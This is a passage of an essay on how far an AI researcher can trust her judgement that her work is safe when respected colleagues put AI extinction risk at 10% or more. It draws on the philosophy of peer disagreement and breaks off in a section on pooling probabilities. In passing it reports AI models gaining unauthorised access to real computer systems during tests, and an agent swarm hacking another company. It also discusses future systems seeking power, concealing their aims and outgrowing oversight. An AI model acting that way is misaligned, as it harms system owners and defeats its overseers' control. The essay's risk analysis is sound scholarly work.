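# How far AI researchers can trust their own judgement that their work is safe when colleagues see a substantial risk of extinction

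## The question and the terms it needs

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their own field is. Some think the chance that AI causes human extinction is too small to plan around. Others, who read the same papers and sometimes work alongside them, put it at 10% or more. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (extinction or disempowerment, for short). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Financial Express reported that he also called the risk from present models low.

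Suppose a researcher has thought about this and concluded that her work is safe. She then learns that colleagues she respects, with much the same training and reading, see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Since they are about as good as she is at this sort of thinking, their disagreement suggests that someone has made a mistake in reasoning, possibly her, even though she has learned no new fact about any AI system. How much should this lower her confidence in her own conclusion?

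### Believing, acting and answering for it

This is at least three questions, though people tend to treat it as one. The first is whether a researcher should keep her estimate of the risk, raise it, or give up having one. The second is what she should do about her job, her project or the next training run while the disagreement lasts. The third is what others could fairly blame her for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates belief from action with the case of a doctor, Laksha, who has to choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, but all agree that it is a close call. She can suspend judgement about which treatment is best, and probably should, but she can't suspend the decision about what to do. If she investigates for another week, she has in effect chosen against surgery for that week. The AI researcher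 is in the same position. Even if she has no idea how large the risk is, she will still either start the training run or not.

What researchers should do depends on more than how likely they think a disaster is. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and someone who puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand may still owe the world some precautions if the disaster is large enough and the precautions take little money or effort.

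Whether a researcher is to blame for her belief is a separate question from whether the belief is true or well supported. A researcher who never met a serious argument for the danger might hold a badly supported belief and be hard to blame for it. Another might be right that her work is harmless and still deserve criticism, because she reached that view by refusing to read anything that might upset her. Some philosophers hold that a person can do no better than believe what still seems true to her after she has heard the other side. Their critics reply that this may excuse her without justifying the belief.

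A person can respond correctly to new evidence and still end up with an unjustified belief, because the belief she started from was unjustified. If the researcher reached her estimate of the risk by wishful thinking, it will still be unjustified after she adjusts it by the right amount in response to her colleagues' views.

### What "my work is safe" can mean

The word "safe" causes at least as much trouble. A researcher who says that her work is safe may have any of these claims in mind:

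- This system will do no serious harm now.
- AI development as a whole will not end in extinction or disempowerment. The chance that it does is the field-level risk.
- My work does not raise that chance. The amount by which one researcher's work raises or lowers the field-level risk is her own contribution.

A researcher can be right that a current system is safe and wrong about future ones. Suppose an engineer tests a chat assistant, finds that it behaves well, and concludes that AI is going to be fine. Suppose also that the assistant behaves well for as long as anyone uses it. Her tests did not cover the systems her company will train three years later, and if one of those escapes human control, she will have been right about the assistant and wrong about the field. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned",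 meaning roughly that they behave as people intend, but said he remained very worried about future ones.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in environments set up by outside parties (Eastern Eye, *Why are companies unable to do anything*). Anyone who had judged those test runs harmless was wrong, but could still be right that AI development will not end in extinction, because unauthorised access to computer systems is far less serious than extinction.

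A researcher's own contribution to risk can differ from the field-level risk in either direction. Someone who uses machine learning to sort microscope slides may think field-level risk is high and be right that her own work adds nothing to it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work is well-intentioned but still speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more able than any human.) If he is right, an alignment researcher could judge the size of the field-level risk correctly and still be wrong about whether her own work lowers or raises it.

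When colleagues give numbers, they are usually estimating the risk from the whole field, not from the researcher's own project. This is true of Hubinger's number, the survey answers, and the 10% to 20% chance of extinction that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites. She therefore can't rebut these estimates by pointing to her project's clean record, but they also don't show that her project is dangerous. To apply a colleague's 10% to her own work, she needs an estimate of how much the field's risk would change if she stopped, which the colleague usually hasn't given.

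### An example researcher, and who counts as her peer

The example researcher in this report is invented. She puts the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI at 0.1%. She does capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more able rather than safer. A typical subject is pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's statement, had done pretraining research for three years there and at OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

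That 0.1% is her credence, the probability that she gives to the claim. Philosophers usually write credences on a scale from 0 to 1, so hers is 0.001. She and a colleague whose credence is 10% both think that AI will probably not destroy humanity, but they differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance that it will.

The numbers may also refer to different events. Hubinger's is the probability that all humans die within ten years. Hers also includes later extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Anyone who gives the narrower event more than 10% must give the broader one at least as much, so the gap between her and Hubinger would stay the same or widen if they answered the same question.

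A figure like 10% can be less exact than it looks. Axios noted that inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The example researcher can reasonably ask a colleague whether his 10% is a considered estimate or mostly a way of saying he doesn't know. But the second answer wouldn't help her much, because someone who doesn't know shouldn't be 99.9% sure that things will turn out well.

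How much she should worry about her colleague's estimate depends partly on how good a judge he is. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as able as you are to judge the question at hand. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, explains this as being in an equally good position on the question, and so equally likely to be right about it. A person's position depends on their ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases and attentiveness. Peers can differ on these as long as the differences cancel out.

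Exact peers hardly exist. An alignment researcher has probably spent more hours on how training might go wrong, while the example researcher may know more about how developers actually train the largest models. Her career is in building these systems, and his rests on the danger being real. It is hard to see how anyone could combine these differences into one measure of whose judgement is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem to judging body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell which of them is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if they did. If that is right, she isn't justified in ignoring a colleague just because she can't call him her exact equal.

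"Equally likely to be right" is ambiguous. Before a researcher hears a colleague's answer, she may think that he will judge the question as well as she does, but also that if he says 10%, he is the one who has made a mistake. Philosophers would then call him her likelihood peer but not her conditional peer. By contrast, two school friends have compared maths homework for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. They know from this record that they are peers in both senses.

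She and her colleague have no such record on extinction. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can use to identify experts: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record. The last is unavailable here. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, was criticising people who put the risk at 10%, but his criticism also applies to 0.1%, since that estimate has no record behind it either.

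The nearest substitute is the superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually from outside AI. That record comes from other questions, and people dispute how well the skill carries over to this one.

### Evidence about oneself

The bare fact of disagreement gives the example researcher mostly higher-order evidence, rather than evidence about the subject itself. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes higher-order evidence as evidence that bears on the reliability or expected accuracy of one's thinking about a topic.

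The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells the standard illustration, in which a pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane. She reads her gauges and works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices her altitude. The thin air at that height can impair a person's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed, and pilots who do this kind of sum there get it right only half the time. The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, but many philosophers think it should make her much less sure that she has enough. Others disagree, arguing that her gauges still support the answer she reached.

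Disagreement may work in a similar way. If a colleague shows the example researcher an experiment in which a model deceived the people training it, he gives her ordinary evidence about AI. If she learns only that he has read what she has read and puts the risk at 10%, she gets evidence about her own reasoning, which may contain a mistake that feels to her like clear thinking.

### Why waiting does not settle it

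In most lines of work, this sort of doubt goes away with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach to self-doubt, in which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. A weather forecaster can do this by looking up all the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. The example researcher can't do the same, because extinction happens at most once and would leave no one to record it.

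She can learn little by waiting. Suppose that her 0.1% and a colleague's 10% both concerned the next ten years, and that a bystander thinks one of the two numbers is correct but has no idea which. If humanity is still here after ten years, an outcome to which she had given 99.9% and he had given 90%, the bystander's confidence in her number should rise from 50% to 99.9 / (99.9 + 90), or about 53%. She might feel vindicated, but her survival for a decade is only weak evidence that she was right. Extinction would have been strong evidence for her colleague's number, but nobody would be around to observe it. After disempowerment, there could be survivors who know who was right, but they would have lost the power to do anything about it.

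Many AI systems have been released and none has ended the world, but that record doesn't show that the risk is below 0.1%, so a researcher has to rely mostly on her arguments that her work is safe. Even if we generously assume that every new system carries the same chance of catastrophe, independently of the others, a hundred releases without a catastrophe would only rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a chance above roughly 3% per release. Ruling out a chance above 0.1% per release would take about 3,000 releases, and the field-level risk would still be higher because it covers all the releases still to come.

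The friendly assumption is also false, because later systems are more capable than earlier ones. Worried and hopeful researchers agree on this more than one might expect. Hubinger's reason is that people can still check what current models do by reading the transcripts, recognise problems when they find them, and train against them. Once a system is smarter than its overseers, its actions may be too complex for them to follow, and they lose the ground truth that made the earlier corrections possible. The method that produced the good record may then fail on the systems where failure would matter most.

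Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, is much more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that automated audits found newer models in 2025 considerably better aligned than their predecessors, and that simple interventions reduced one type of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models to "essentially 0". He expects researchers to build an automated alignment researcher in small steps, adjusting the safeguards as they go, and then to hand it the hard part. Yet he too describes the work so far as "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) takes a position in between. It argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

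Optimists also have a reply that does not depend on the models being easy. They say that people, companies and governments fix problems as they emerge, and that this is why past doomsday scenarios such as the Y2K bug mostly did not play out. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* sets out this view alongside an incident from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. The incident can be read as a failure of control in a present system, or as the kind of failure optimists expect, small enough for people to notice and respond to. Choosing between these readings requires a view on whether later failures will be as visible, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

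Experience does bear on parts of the argument. At the start of 2024 Hubinger gave a 5% to 10% chance that pretraining on a large enough scale would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model. Developers scaled up pretraining without this happening, and by late 2025 he had lowered his estimate to between 1% and 5%. The danger he rated highest, at 20% to 25%, was that long training on tasks such as running a business would favour systems that seek power and conceal their aims. Little evidence could have changed that estimate, because in his view developers had barely begun that kind of training. The example researcher can also test individual steps of the argument against experience, provided she has said beforehand which observations would change her mind. For her overall estimate of the risk she has to rely on arguments, and others have weighed the same arguments and reached estimates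 a hundred times higher, though she has no clear reason to think them worse judges than herself.

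## Philosophical arguments about disagreement between peers

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years about what someone in the example researcher's position should believe. Conciliationists hold that she should move her credence towards that of a peer who disagrees with her, while defenders of the steadfast view hold that she may sometimes keep it unchanged. Both camps accept that her response should depend on how good a judge her colleague is. According to Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, they disagree about whether she may use her own reasoning about the disputed question to decide how much weight to give his opinion.

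### The case for moving towards a peer

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts with a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, while another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel about as sure as usual. Christensen thinks the first diner should clearly become less sure of $43. He also thinks, a little more tentatively, that she should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

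Few philosophers dispute this, but it is harder to show that less tidy questions work the same way. Christensen next considers two weather forecasters with the same data, the same training and equally good records, whose models require judgement as well as arithmetic. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Suppose the first had asked herself beforehand who would more likely be mistaken if they reached those two numbers. She would have said that either was equally likely. She now has a convincing line of reasoning for her answer, but she knew in advance that she would have one whoever was wrong, so it gives her no new reason to think the mistake is her colleague's.

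Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues against favouring one's own answer in a disagreement with a peer. In his example, two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right in about seventy and will be practically certain that she is the better judge. Elga calls this bootstrapping and thinks it absurd, even if she is the better judge, because she has only compared her verdicts with her friend's and favoured her own, which is not evidence that she judges better.

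Elga concludes that people should hold what he calls the equal weight view. When an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. The example researcher can apply this even if she made up her mind about AI risk years before she met her colleague. She can ask how good a judge she takes him to be, leaving aside her own reasoning about the risk and what she knows of his, so "before" need not refer to time. The circumstances can include how tired they both were, how sure each felt, and how absurd each found the other's answer. Elga says that, despite its name, the view does not in general mean averaging the two credences.

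### What the independence requirement rules out

Both arguments rely on the independence requirement, which Christensen calls Independence. Under this rule, when someone assesses the credentials of another person's opinion about a claim to decide whether and how far to change her own, she must do so "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" her initial opinion.

Without a rule like this, the researcher in the example could argue that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone, so her colleague is wrong to put the chance at 10%, and his opinion gives her no reason to reconsider. A complete beginner could dismiss a whole field of experts in the same way.

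A researcher may still discount a colleague's opinion on other grounds, such as drink, exhaustion, a poor record or a well-known bias. Sometimes she may even discount it because of what he says. Christensen imagines that the second diner announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill. On Christensen's explanation, the first diner can dismiss this because she has made a check that people hardly ever get wrong (no share can exceed the total) and has good reason to think that her friend hasn't made it. Although she seems to be relying on her own reasoning about the bill, she is relying on how reliable that kind of check is, whoever makes it.

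The example researcher might hope to dismiss her colleague's 10% as a diner could dismiss the $450 answer. She would need a check on extinction risk that is about as hard to get wrong as comparing a share with a total, and a reason to think he had skipped it. It is hard to say what that check would be. He may also find her 0.1% as ridiculous as she finds his 10%. Elga considers two diners who each think the other's answer insane, and who have had many such quarrels in which each had to back down about half the time. Elga thinks they should treat their answers as equally likely to be right.

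Even if the researcher is 99.9% sure that her work is safe, she has reason to take her colleague's disagreement seriously. In another of Christensen's cases, a lottery has a million tickets, and each holder adds up three numbers printed on the ticket to get the number that goes into the draw. You add up your friend's numbers and find that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says she has won. Assuming she isn't joking, you should now be far less sure that she lost, even though the odds against her winning were a million to one, because she is no more likely than you to have made a mistake in the addition. If the researcher's 99.9% rests on a chain of argument about how AI systems will develop, her colleague's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction gives her a reason to check that chain for a mistake, however unlikely extinction seemed to her at the start.

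### Kelly's defence of good reasoning

Thomas Kelly has given the best-known defence of keeping your belief when a peer disagrees. In the first version, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argued that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments on a question, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make your belief less rational. If two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, at most one of them has read it correctly, and Kelly saw no reason why that person should revise their view.

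Kelly (2010) withdrew part of this in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound and she is right to be confident in it. She shows it to one colleague after another, making sure they don't influence each other, and every one says it contains a mistake. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. If the whole profession's disagreement should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should already have lowered it a little. Otherwise she could go to each new colleague as confident as she was before seeing the last.

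Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. In one of his examples, two people share evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One arrives at 0.2 and the other, through bad reasoning, at 0.8. If they split the difference they end at 0.5, and they would have ended there whatever the evidence supported. Kelly finds it strange that evidence which mattered a great deal before they met should stop mattering once they compare credences. In a second example, the evidence supports 0.3, but the two people arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8. If compromise were enough to make a belief reasonable, two people who had both misjudged the evidence could become justified in their shared error by talking to each other.

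Christensen replies to the second case that the two people have responded properly to one piece of evidence, which is each other's opinions, but are still unjustified because of how they began. On the first case, he argues that the same fact can be evidence for one person and irrelevant to another. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, with a 50% chance that he took the drug rather than a placebo. This should make him much less confident in his answer to an algebra problem, but it gives a bystander working on the same problem no reason for doubt. Similarly, the person who reasoned well has learned that an equally good reasoner got a different result, and she can't use her own result to check itself. Both the original evidence and his peer's disagreement count against the person who reasoned badly.

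On Kelly's Total Evidence View, reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions, and the relative weight of the two varies from case to case. A sound proof is extremely strong evidence, so one colleague's doubt should only slightly reduce confidence in its conclusion. When two spectators glimpse the finish of a horse race and disagree about which horse won, their evidence is weak, and Kelly agrees with Elga that both should suspend judgement.

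This helps the example researcher less than she might expect. Nobody has anything like a proof that advanced AI will or won't be harmless, and the record so far doesn't show whether her estimate or her colleague's is more accurate. When the direct evidence is this weak, the Total Evidence View should also lead her to give his opinion a good deal of weight. How much depends partly on how good her original reasoning was, which is what she was trying to find out. Kelly replies that someone who correctly recognises what her evidence supports is usually better justified in her belief than someone who gets it wrong, even if the two feel equally certain. He may well be right, and if her reasoning is good, she is entitled to more confidence than a strict conciliationist would allow. But a colleague who has reasoned badly will also believe that he has recognised what the evidence supports, so she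 can't tell whether she has reasoned well just from believing that she has.

Kelly also warns against simply counting how many people hold each view. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which hold in virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. He couldn't believe this was an accident. If students mostly adopt their teacher's view, a hundred students add little to the evidence that the teacher's opinion already provides. Twenty worried researchers who learned the case for danger from the same few essays therefore count for much less than twenty who worked it out separately. The same is true of twenty untroubled researchers who learned from each other that nobody serious worries about extinction.

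### Cases where one person may hold firm

Lackey (2008), in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance*, calls philosophers nonconformists if they think a person can rationally keep her belief when a peer rejects it. Her own position lies between theirs and that of their opponents. In one of her examples, two colleagues are working out how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday. One colleague says that makes four, and the other, apparently in earnest, denies that two and two are four. Lackey thinks the first can keep her belief with no loss of confidence.

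Her explanation is that people know things about themselves that they don't know about others. The first colleague can tell that she isn't joking, drunk or having a breakdown, but she can't be as sure of this about him. When a belief is as well supported as "two and two are four", it is more likely that something is wrong with him than that she has made a mistake. With the restaurant bill, this self-knowledge makes hardly any difference, because sober and sincere people often get mental arithmetic wrong.

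Sober and sincere people often get forecasts about technology wrong, so Lackey's exception doesn't apply to the example researcher's 0.1% estimate. Her self-knowledge could even lower her confidence, for example if she knows that she read the main arguments for danger only once, quickly, and was hoping to find a flaw in them.

### Permissivism

Another defence of holding firm is that both researchers might be reasonable. Permissivists think the same evidence can make more than one credence, or level of confidence, in a claim rational. The opposing uniqueness thesis is that any body of evidence makes exactly one credence rational. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one, who each regard the other's credence as perfectly reasonable. He can't see why they should have to change their credences when they meet. He thinks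 defenders of the equal weight view must deny that such a case is possible, which commits them to uniqueness, a claim he considers very strong.

Christensen tests permissivism with two doctors who have examined the same seriously ill patient. Two theories could explain the symptoms. One doctor gives theory A a 65% probability because it is simpler, while the other gives theory B 65% because it fits the data a bit better. If A is true, the treatment most likely to save the patient is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks the first doctor could not reasonably tell her colleague that the evidence supports his opinion just as well as hers, but that she happens to hold hers and is therefore ordering the painful treatment. If she believes that his way of weighing the evidence leads to the truth as often as hers, she has no reason to expect hers to be the accurate one this time.

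Kelly's example concerns credences that are close together, unlike 0.1% and 10%. A permissivist could say that thin evidence allows a wide range of credences, which seems plausible for a technology without precedent. But if the researcher grants that 10% is as reasonable a reading of the evidence as 0.1%, she can hardly tell the people who would bear the risk that it is 0.1%, though she can tell them that this is her own estimate and that other reasonable people's are far higher. Christensen mentions another possibility, that there is only one rational response to the evidence but it is a range of credences. In that case the researcher's mistake would be holding any single figure so firmly.

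### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Weatherson points out that the conciliationists' equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject. A philosopher who accepts the view and regards those critics as her peers should, by her own principle, lose confidence in it. If she loses enough, she no longer has a reason to conciliate about anything else. Kelly's 2005 view avoids this problem. He admits he finds it unsettling that people he respects reject his view of disagreement, but the view itself implies that this gives him no good reason to doubt it.

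Elga replied in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010). He granted that a conciliatory view is incoherent if it applies to everything, including itself, so he made an exception for disputes about how to respond to disagreement. He argued that this exception isn't arbitrary, though it looks like special pleading, because every basic policy for forming opinions needs the same one. He compared such a policy to a consumer magazine that rates other consumer magazines as well as toasters. Its editors can't consistently advise readers to follow both its own toaster ratings and a rival's conflicting ones. Similarly, he argued, any basic policy has to favour itself over its competitors.

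Many philosophers remain unpersuaded by conciliationism. Christensen told 3:16 AM, which publishes interviews with philosophers, that he is significantly less confident in it than he would be if all the excellent people in his field accepted it. He added that he is probably still a bit more confident than conciliationism would allow.

This objection doesn't help the example researcher much. If it succeeds, it shows that nobody can apply one particular rule to every question. She would still have to decide how much weight to give her colleague's opinion about extinction. Kelly, who rejects the equal weight view, thinks that peers' opinions usually count for something. If the researcher is unsure whether her colleague's estimate deserves as much weight as hers or only a little, she has no grounds for giving it none.

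### Aumann's agreement theorem

Economists reached a much stronger-looking result by mathematics. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot agree to disagree. Kelly lists three conditions:

- Both people update their probabilities by Bayesian conditionalization, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.
- They have common priors, meaning that they started from the same probabilities before either saw any evidence.
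- Their current opinions are common knowledge. Each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

If all three hold, their numbers must be the same, even if they have seen different evidence and told each other nothing about it beyond the numbers.

The example researcher's numbers illustrate the proof. Let M be the set of possible situations that fit everything that is common knowledge between her and her colleague, including their two credences. Her private evidence could be any of several things compatible with M, and since her credence is common knowledge, she would be at 0.1% whichever it was. The probability of extinction given M is the weighted average of her credences across these possibilities, so it must also be 0.1%. The same argument applied to his private evidence makes it 10%. But they started from the same prior, and a single prior can't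 give extinction two different probabilities given M. So they can't be at 0.1% and 10% while all three conditions hold.

Real researchers meet none of the conditions of Aumann's theorem. Nobody updates perfectly. A colleague who says "10%" may be speaking loosely, so hearing the figure doesn't make their credence common knowledge in Aumann's sense. The lack of common priors matters most. As Kelly observes, people with common priors already agree about what any possible piece of evidence would show. Two researchers who have read the same papers and reached estimates a hundredfold apart evidently had no such agreement. Later work has relaxed some of Aumann's conditions, but Kelly reports that nobody has managed to remove the need for common priors. He concludes that the theorem has no bearing on peers who share their evidence and still disagree.

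The economist Robin Hanson has asked what people with different priors, or starting assumptions, think about where those priors came from. If the example researcher's priors came from her temperament, her teachers and the lab that first hired her, and her colleague got his just as haphazardly, why should she expect hers to be the accurate ones? This argument supports conciliation, but it doesn't rest on a theorem. A steadfast philosopher can answer that everybody has to reason from some starting point, and that acquiring it by accident doesn't make it wrong.

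### When people disagree about everything nearby

Elga himself offers what may be the confident researcher's best defence. Critics objected that his view would make people give up all their controversial opinions. He replied with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from a dying infant, and whether rights matter much in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer. Elga even allows that if Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, learning that Beth disagrees should make Ann more confident.

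The AI dispute has some of this structure. A person who expects catastrophe usually has views on whether trained systems will come to pursue their own aims, how fast capabilities will grow, whether people will notice failures in time to correct them, and how companies behave under competition. The example researcher may think her colleague is wrong about nearly all of these. She could then say that he is intelligent and well read but not her peer on the question of extinction.

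He can likewise say that she has misjudged the same four or five questions, so her 0.1% gives him no reason to change his own estimate. Elga's account allows both of them to reason this way. An outsider choosing between them would learn nothing from their distrust of each other. If both also became more confident in their own views, their estimates would move further apart each time they talked.

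One objection to Elga is that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as a single dispute with Beth and set aside her reasoning about all of it. He replies that once Ann has set aside so much of her outlook, there is no fact about how reliable she would take Beth to be, so the equal weight view doesn't settle what she should believe. If he is right, the view no longer implies that Ann has to move toward Beth's position, but she hasn't gained a reason to think her own is correct.

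Elga limits the defence to disagreements so deep that the two people have no common ground from which to assess each other. He thinks that if Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only on abortion and a few closely related matters, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer, or nearly one. Many disputes between AI researchers look more like this version of Ann and Beth's case. Hubinger and Leike, for instance, share much of their outlook and differ mainly on whether researchers can reach safe oversight of far more capable systems in manageable steps. The example researcher probably shares even more with a colleague from her own lab, including the technical training they both use to judge evidence about models.

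Elga suggests a way for people to find out whom they count as a peer. They can ask who would more likely be right if they and the other person considered an unfamiliar question in the same area and disagreed about it. The example researcher could try this with a question such as whether a new training method will make models hide their mistakes. If she expects her colleague to be right about as often as she is, she already treats him as nearly her equal on a matter close to the one in dispute. If she expects to do better, they can write down their answers and test them. Unlike Ann and Beth, they can settle some of the questions surrounding their dispute by experiment.

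### Not having studied the arguments, and having rejected them

So far the example researcher has had arguments for her view of the risk. Severin Field's survey found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with basic safety concepts, which suggests that many capabilities researchers have no such arguments. A researcher like that may have based her 0.1% estimate on a general feeling that predictions of doom never come true.

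The defences of holding firm don't cover a researcher who hasn't studied the arguments about extinction risk, because she is not the peer of a colleague who has, however good she is at her job. Kelly's original thesis applied only to people who had thoroughly scrutinised the evidence. He thought it uncontroversial that someone who has looked at a question hastily should give considerable weight to the judgement of someone who has looked at it carefully, unless the hasty one has some compensating advantage. Steadfast and conciliatory philosophers would therefore both tell the researcher to move towards her colleague's view or to study the arguments herself.

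She can reasonably reply that people who study an unusual danger in depth often found it plausible to begin with, much as people who study theology tend to have been believers already, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. She can also say that no one has time to investigate every alarming claim. These are reasons to give the specialists' opinion less weight, but they aren't evidence for an estimate of 0.1%. To dismiss the arguments unread, she would need some other good sign that they are worthless, such as the verdict of people who had examined them and had no stake in the answer.

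A researcher who has studied the arguments and rejected them is better placed, because she can say which step she thinks fails. She may doubt, for example, that systems trained on human text will acquire aims of their own, or that a dangerous system could stay hidden for long. Under the independence requirement she can't cite this objection as proof that her colleague is a poor judge, but she can find out whether he has heard it. If he hasn't, she has an argument that he lacks, and they were not peers on this question. If he has an answer that she hadn't considered, he has the advantage.

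Kelly compares exchanging reasons to opening up two thermometers that show different temperatures. Peers who share their reasoning can examine it and may find the fault, which they can't do if they exchange only numbers. Conciliationists reply that this helps only someone who can recognise a fault, and the disagreement gives her a reason to doubt that she can. I think both points hold. Exchanging reasons may expose a mistake, but if it doesn't, the two peers still have to decide how to respond to their disagreement, and they have less reason to suppose that one of them simply missed something.

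### Deferring to experts at large

The example researcher has more than one colleague, and she could ask whether her own view of the arguments should count at all once she knows what the experts think. Elga accepts that in an idealised case, where 99 people she counts as peers have assessed a question independently, her own assessment should count for only about a hundredth of the total.

In the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis recommends something similar for ordinary life. He argues that on most questions people should pay almost no attention to which view they personally find most persuasive, and should go by an idealised consensus of experts instead. If you looked at yourself from outside, as one moderately informed person among many, you would seldom bet on that person against the people who know the subject best. Lewis still wants people to think for themselves,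 and he distinguishes the credence someone reaches through her own reasoning from the credence she has all things considered, which also takes account of what others believe. The example researcher could go on defending 0.1% in seminars, so that others benefit from her reasoning, and use a higher number when a decision depends on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same autumn. His main example is the Bank of Japan. For years he believed, following some economists who blogged, that the bank's monetary policy was far too tight and was costing the country enormous sums. Modesty would have required him to assume that the bank's governors knew better. When new leadership loosened the policy, growth improved, and he took this as confirmation. He argued that the governors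 had little to gain personally from getting the answer right, and that an outsider could see this and judge which of the disagreeing experts had the better argument, without being a better economist than the governors. On his account, how far to trust a body of experts depends on whether its members are rewarded for being correct.

One success doesn't show that the method works, since people remember the times they were right against the experts and forget the times they were wrong. Lewis's supporters can add that cranks also have explanations of why the experts have bad incentives. Yudkowsky responds to this kind of worry by recommending that people test their judgement on many small questions where they will learn the answer, instead of adopting a general policy of distrusting themselves, but no such test exists for extinction itself.

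Modesty would require both of these confident people to change their estimates of the risk from AI. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and deferring to the spread of expert opinion would lower his estimate a lot. It would raise the example researcher's, since many of the AI researchers surveyed put the risk far above hers. How much hers rose would depend on who counts as an expert, which Lewis's rule doesn't specify. The experts could be people who build AI systems, people who study their dangers or people with good forecasting records, and she would have to use some of her own judgement to choose between these groups.

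A researcher might instead follow Yudkowsky and ask who gets rewarded for being right. She and her worried colleague each have a career that favours one answer, and neither will lose a salary for misjudging the risk of extinction by a factor of a hundred. If this makes expert opinion on AI risk less trustworthy than expert opinion on bridges, that applies to her own opinion as well as her colleague's.

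## How much a colleague's estimate should move one's own

If the example researcher accepts that her colleague's 10% should count for something, she still has to work out whether it moves her from 0.1% to 0.2%, to 1% or to 5%. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for pooling, or combining several people's probabilities into one. The common rules usually give similar answers when everyone's estimate lies between 10% and 90%, but not for 0.1% and 10%, so she could justify very different conclusions by picking the rule that suits her.

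### Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds

The simplest rule is linear pooling, a weighted average of the probabilities. If her credence is p, her colleague's is q, and she gives him a weight w between 0 and 1, her new credence is

(1 − w) × p + w × q

With equal weights this comes to (0.1% + 10%) / 2, or 5.05%.

Log-odds pooling works with odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so hers are 1 to 999 and his are 1 to 9. The natural logarithms of these odds are −6.91 and −2.20. She takes a weighted average of the logarithms and converts it back into a probability:

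ln(new odds) = (1 − w) × ln(p / (1 − p)) + w × ln(q / (1 − q))

With equal weights the average is −4.55, which means odds of about 1 to 95 and a probability of about 1.04%. With less weight on the colleague, the two rules give these results:

| Weight on the colleague | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
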